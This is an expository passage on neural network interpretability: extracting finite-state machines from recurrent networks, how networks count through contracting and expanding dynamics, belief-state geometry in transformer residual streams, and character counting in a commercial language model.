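Kolen's other argument concerns the observer. Imagine a dot on a spinning wheel, and someone who notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs of "r" followed by runs of "l" of almost the same length. If we collect the records of wheels with many different speeds, no finite-state machine can describe them all, because it would have to match runs of any length. The collection needs a context-free grammar, the kind that also describes nested brackets. If the observer adds a middle region,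 the record has three matching runs, and describing the collection now takes a still more powerful kind of grammar, called context-sensitive. The wheels haven't changed. (The example depends on pooling many wheels, since a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of run in the two-region version.)

The clusters may not come from training. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994), Kolen gave random weights to a network with two hidden units and, without training it, fed it strings from a grammar used in several earlier studies. The network's states clustered neatly by the last two symbols, which also determine the grammar's state, so the clusters matched the grammar.

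Suppose a network has one unit, with an activation between 0 and 1, and each input, 0 or 1, moves the activation halfway towards the input's value, so $h_t = (h_{t-1} + x_t)/2$. After a 1, the activation is at least 0.5. After 0 and then 1, it is between 0.5 and 0.75, and after two 1s, between 0.75 and 1. Any network whose inputs shrink the space in this way will group its states by recent input. A similar point follows from Thornton's complaint about cluster trees and from the later experiments with sparse autoencoders on random transformers.

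Kolen accepted that his objection is less serious if the aim is only to obtain a good machine. An engineer with that aim can extract the machine, test it and throw the network away. The objection applies when someone presents the machine as an account of how the network works.

### Querying the network

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided fixing the regions in advance by using L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* builds a finite-state machine from a teacher's answers to queries. Here the teacher was the trained network, which classified strings as belonging to a language or not.

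L\* tests whether particular strings belong to the language and proposes the smallest machine consistent with the answers. The method checks this machine against a second one, built from a rough division of the hidden states. That division begins as a single region. When the two machines disagree about a string, the network classifies it. If the proposed machine was wrong, L\* uses the string to correct it. If the division was too coarse, the method splits one region and resumes the comparison. Every state in the final machine therefore exists because an actual string required it, not because of how an observer divided the space.

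The method recovered the right machine for each of seven small standard languages in under two seconds. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) later extracted faithful machines for the same languages using a different method, described in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*.

The method also found errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses was 100% accurate on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the network's behaviour was so irregular that Weiss and colleagues couldn't extract an accurate machine from it. After 178 seconds they had one with 134 states, and its accuracy was close to chance. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced a machine that rejected every string.

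Agreement between the two machines doesn't prove that either matches the network on every string. The result shows which strings the network accepts but little about how its activations produce the answer, because the hidden states serve mainly to find informative questions.

Another limit is that a finite-state machine can only approximate the language of balanced brackets, because it needs a new state for every extra level of nesting. For networks trained on this language, each machine that L\* proposed handled brackets up to some depth, and each correction raised that depth by one. The method reached depth eight, compared with two or three when random strings replaced the hidden-state comparison.

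### Paths through hidden unit space

In 1991 Elman complained that cluster trees de-emphasize how a network moves from state to state. A state may matter because of which states the network can move to next, and a tree doesn't show this.

Elman's network had 70 hidden units and learned to predict the next word in sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". After training, Elman fed it new sentences, recorded the hidden state after each word, and plotted the states along principal components. The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. The paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" stayed apart through the identical words in the middle, then came together after the main verb, when the subject's number no longer affected which words could follow.

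Plots of the first and eleventh components showed how the network handled embedded clauses. A simple sentence traced a path from subject to verb to object, and a relative clause traced nearly the same shape, shifted to the left and slightly down. A clause inside that clause shifted the shape again. The network could therefore use the same pattern for every clause, with the pattern's position indicating how deeply the clause was embedded. After about three levels, the copies became unreliable and subject-verb agreement got worse.

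Elman had to pick the components that made this pattern visible, so plotting paths still depends on the observer's choices. He also didn't alter the states to test whether the predictions changed. But the plots suggested how a network might keep track of depth without a separate state for each level, and simpler networks made it possible to work out the mechanism.

### Counting by shrinking and stretching

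In the simplest language that requires counting, each string is some number of "a"s followed by the same number of "b"s. A network that reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next can't predict when the "b"s will start, but after the first "b" it should be able to predict exactly when the string will end.

One number is enough to do this. Start at 1, halve the number for each "a", and double it for each "b":

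| Symbol | start | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

An output unit that switches on above 0.75 will signal the end of the string at the right moment, whether the string has three "a"s or thirty.

Zero is a fixed point of both operations, since halving or doubling it leaves it unchanged. Halving moves every other value towards zero, and doubling moves it away. The network counts correctly because the two rates cancel (0.5 × 2 = 1). If each "b" multiplied the value by only 1.9, the final value would be $0.95^n$ after $n$ of each symbol. This stays above 0.75 up to $n = 5$ but falls below it at $n = 6$, where the network would predict another "b".

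No finite set of clusters can capture this process. Suppose we divide the values into 100 clusters and feed in strings of 1 to 101 "a"s. At least two of these counts, say $i$ and $j$, must share a cluster. After $i$ "b"s, the first string is complete and the other isn't, so a machine that treats the cluster as one state must get at least one of them wrong. Cluster analysis would also merge the values after 10 and 11 "a"s, which differ by less than 0.0005, although the two strings must end at different times.

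In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 recurrent networks, each with two hidden units, on strings with up to 11 "a"s. After two million inputs, four networks could handle 12 "a"s and one could handle 18. One hidden unit's activation swung back and forth around a fixed point in ever smaller steps during the "a"s, and the other's swung outwards in ever larger steps during the "b"s, which they compared to winding up a spring and letting it unwind. They had expected to find a unit whose activation rose steadily with the count.

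Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the remaining distance by a roughly constant rate. The rates are the eigenvalues of a Jacobian, the same kind of table of slopes that the Jacobian lens uses, here for the effect of one hidden state on the next. A rate between -1 and 1 shrinks the distance, a rate outside that range stretches it, and a negative rate makes the state swing from side to side. *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) measured the main rates in four networks. If the explanation is right, the products should be close to 1 in the networks that count well:

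| Largest $n$ handled | Rate for "a" | Rate for "b" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | -0.710 | -1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | -0.637 | -1.536 | 0.98 |

Four networks are a small sample, but the difference is large. Matching rates are also not enough, because the first "b" has to move the state to a place where the stretching acts only on the small remainder left by the "a"s. In a more direct test, Wiles and Elman slightly changed the feedback weights of their best network by hand, and its range rose from about 20 "a"s to 85. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman published a full account of this mechanism in 1999.

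The method needs great precision. In the halving example, an error of -0.0001 after the last "a" doubles with every "b". It grows to about -0.10 after 10 "b"s, which is harmless, and to -0.41 after 12, which makes the network miss the end of the string. Real networks have limited precision, so strictly speaking each is a finite-state machine with an enormous number of states. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, accept this but argue that it is a poor description. A state diagram of one network that counted to 49 would need about 100 states, whereas four directions and their rates describe the same behaviour. The diagram would also give no reason to expect a network to handle strings longer than those in training, as several did.

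The same mechanism also works for strings with equal numbers of "a"s, "b"s and "c"s. During the "b"s, the state moves away from a fixed point in one direction, which counts down the "a"s, and approaches it in another, which counts up for the "c"s. The network needs one more pair of matching rates for this language, which conventional theory puts in a harder class because a machine that can add and remove symbols only at the top of a single stack cannot recognise it.

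### Belief states in transformers

Transformers compute each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, rather than feeding a hidden state back into themselves as recurrent networks do. Researchers can still ask what a token's residual stream vector encodes about the sequence so far.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted the arrangement of these positions before looking for it. They generated training data from hidden processes, which move between a few states that the observer can't see and produce a token at each move. In one of their examples, the process writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts in the middle has to work out where in the cycle the process is. A belief state is the list of probabilities for the possible positions. After a token $x$,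 the belief $\eta$ becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of each move that produces $x$, and the bottom line (with $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For this process, the formula gives:

| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
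|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The beliefs in the first and last rows give the same probabilities for the next digit but different probabilities for later digits. Two consecutive 0s have a probability of 1/6 at the start and are impossible after "1, 0". Keeping the two beliefs distinct therefore helps even a network trained only to predict the next token, because the difference will affect a later prediction.

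With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression, a kind of probe, to look for the beliefs in its 64 residual stream activations. They found a plane in which the points formed the predicted fractal.

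To rule out a chance pattern, they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and checked it on the rest, where the fractal still appeared. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became clearer during training. This improvement matters because the belief formula applies the same few operations repeatedly, much like Kolen's random networks, which had produced orderly clusters without training.

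Another process produced two random digits and then a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. No single layer represented them well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the points matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-digit predictions much less well (0.31). So the activations held more information than predicting the next digit required.

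Shai and colleagues didn't alter the activations and acknowledge that they haven't shown how, or whether, the transformer carries out the updates. Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Nobody knows the hidden process behind natural language. A full list of beliefs would also have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could hold only a compressed version.

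### Counting characters in a language model

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied counting in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has lines of a fixed width, the model has to predict where each line will break. If lines hold 50 characters and 45 are in use, an eight-letter word must go on a new line. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break.

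Gurnee and colleagues found that as the running count changes, the activations move along a curve within a small number of dimensions. Within a family of sparse features, different features are active for different ranges of the count, and so cover different stretches of the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Like clusters of states, a list of the features could suggest separate categories when the underlying quantity varies smoothly.

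To decide when to break the line, the model must compare the count with the line width. According to Gurnee and colleagues, attention heads do this by "twisting" the curves. In a simplified example on a circle, each character turns a pointer by 2 degrees, and a second pointer marks the line width. If both pointers have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when the line is full. If a head first turns the count's pointer forward by 10 degrees, the dot product is highest with five characters left. Several heads with different twists could together determine how much room remains.

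The researchers also intervened on the model's activations to test this account, and found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they liken to visual illusions. Their evidence that the model uses the representation is therefore stronger than the evidence from the belief-state study, which only read the activations. The count may lie on a curve that the Jacobian lens's number directions largely miss, which may explain why swapping those directions had no effect on line breaks.

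*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking task on models with public weights and found that model size alone didn't determine performance. Sparse features again responded most strongly at particular positions in the line and less on either side. Automatic descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting.
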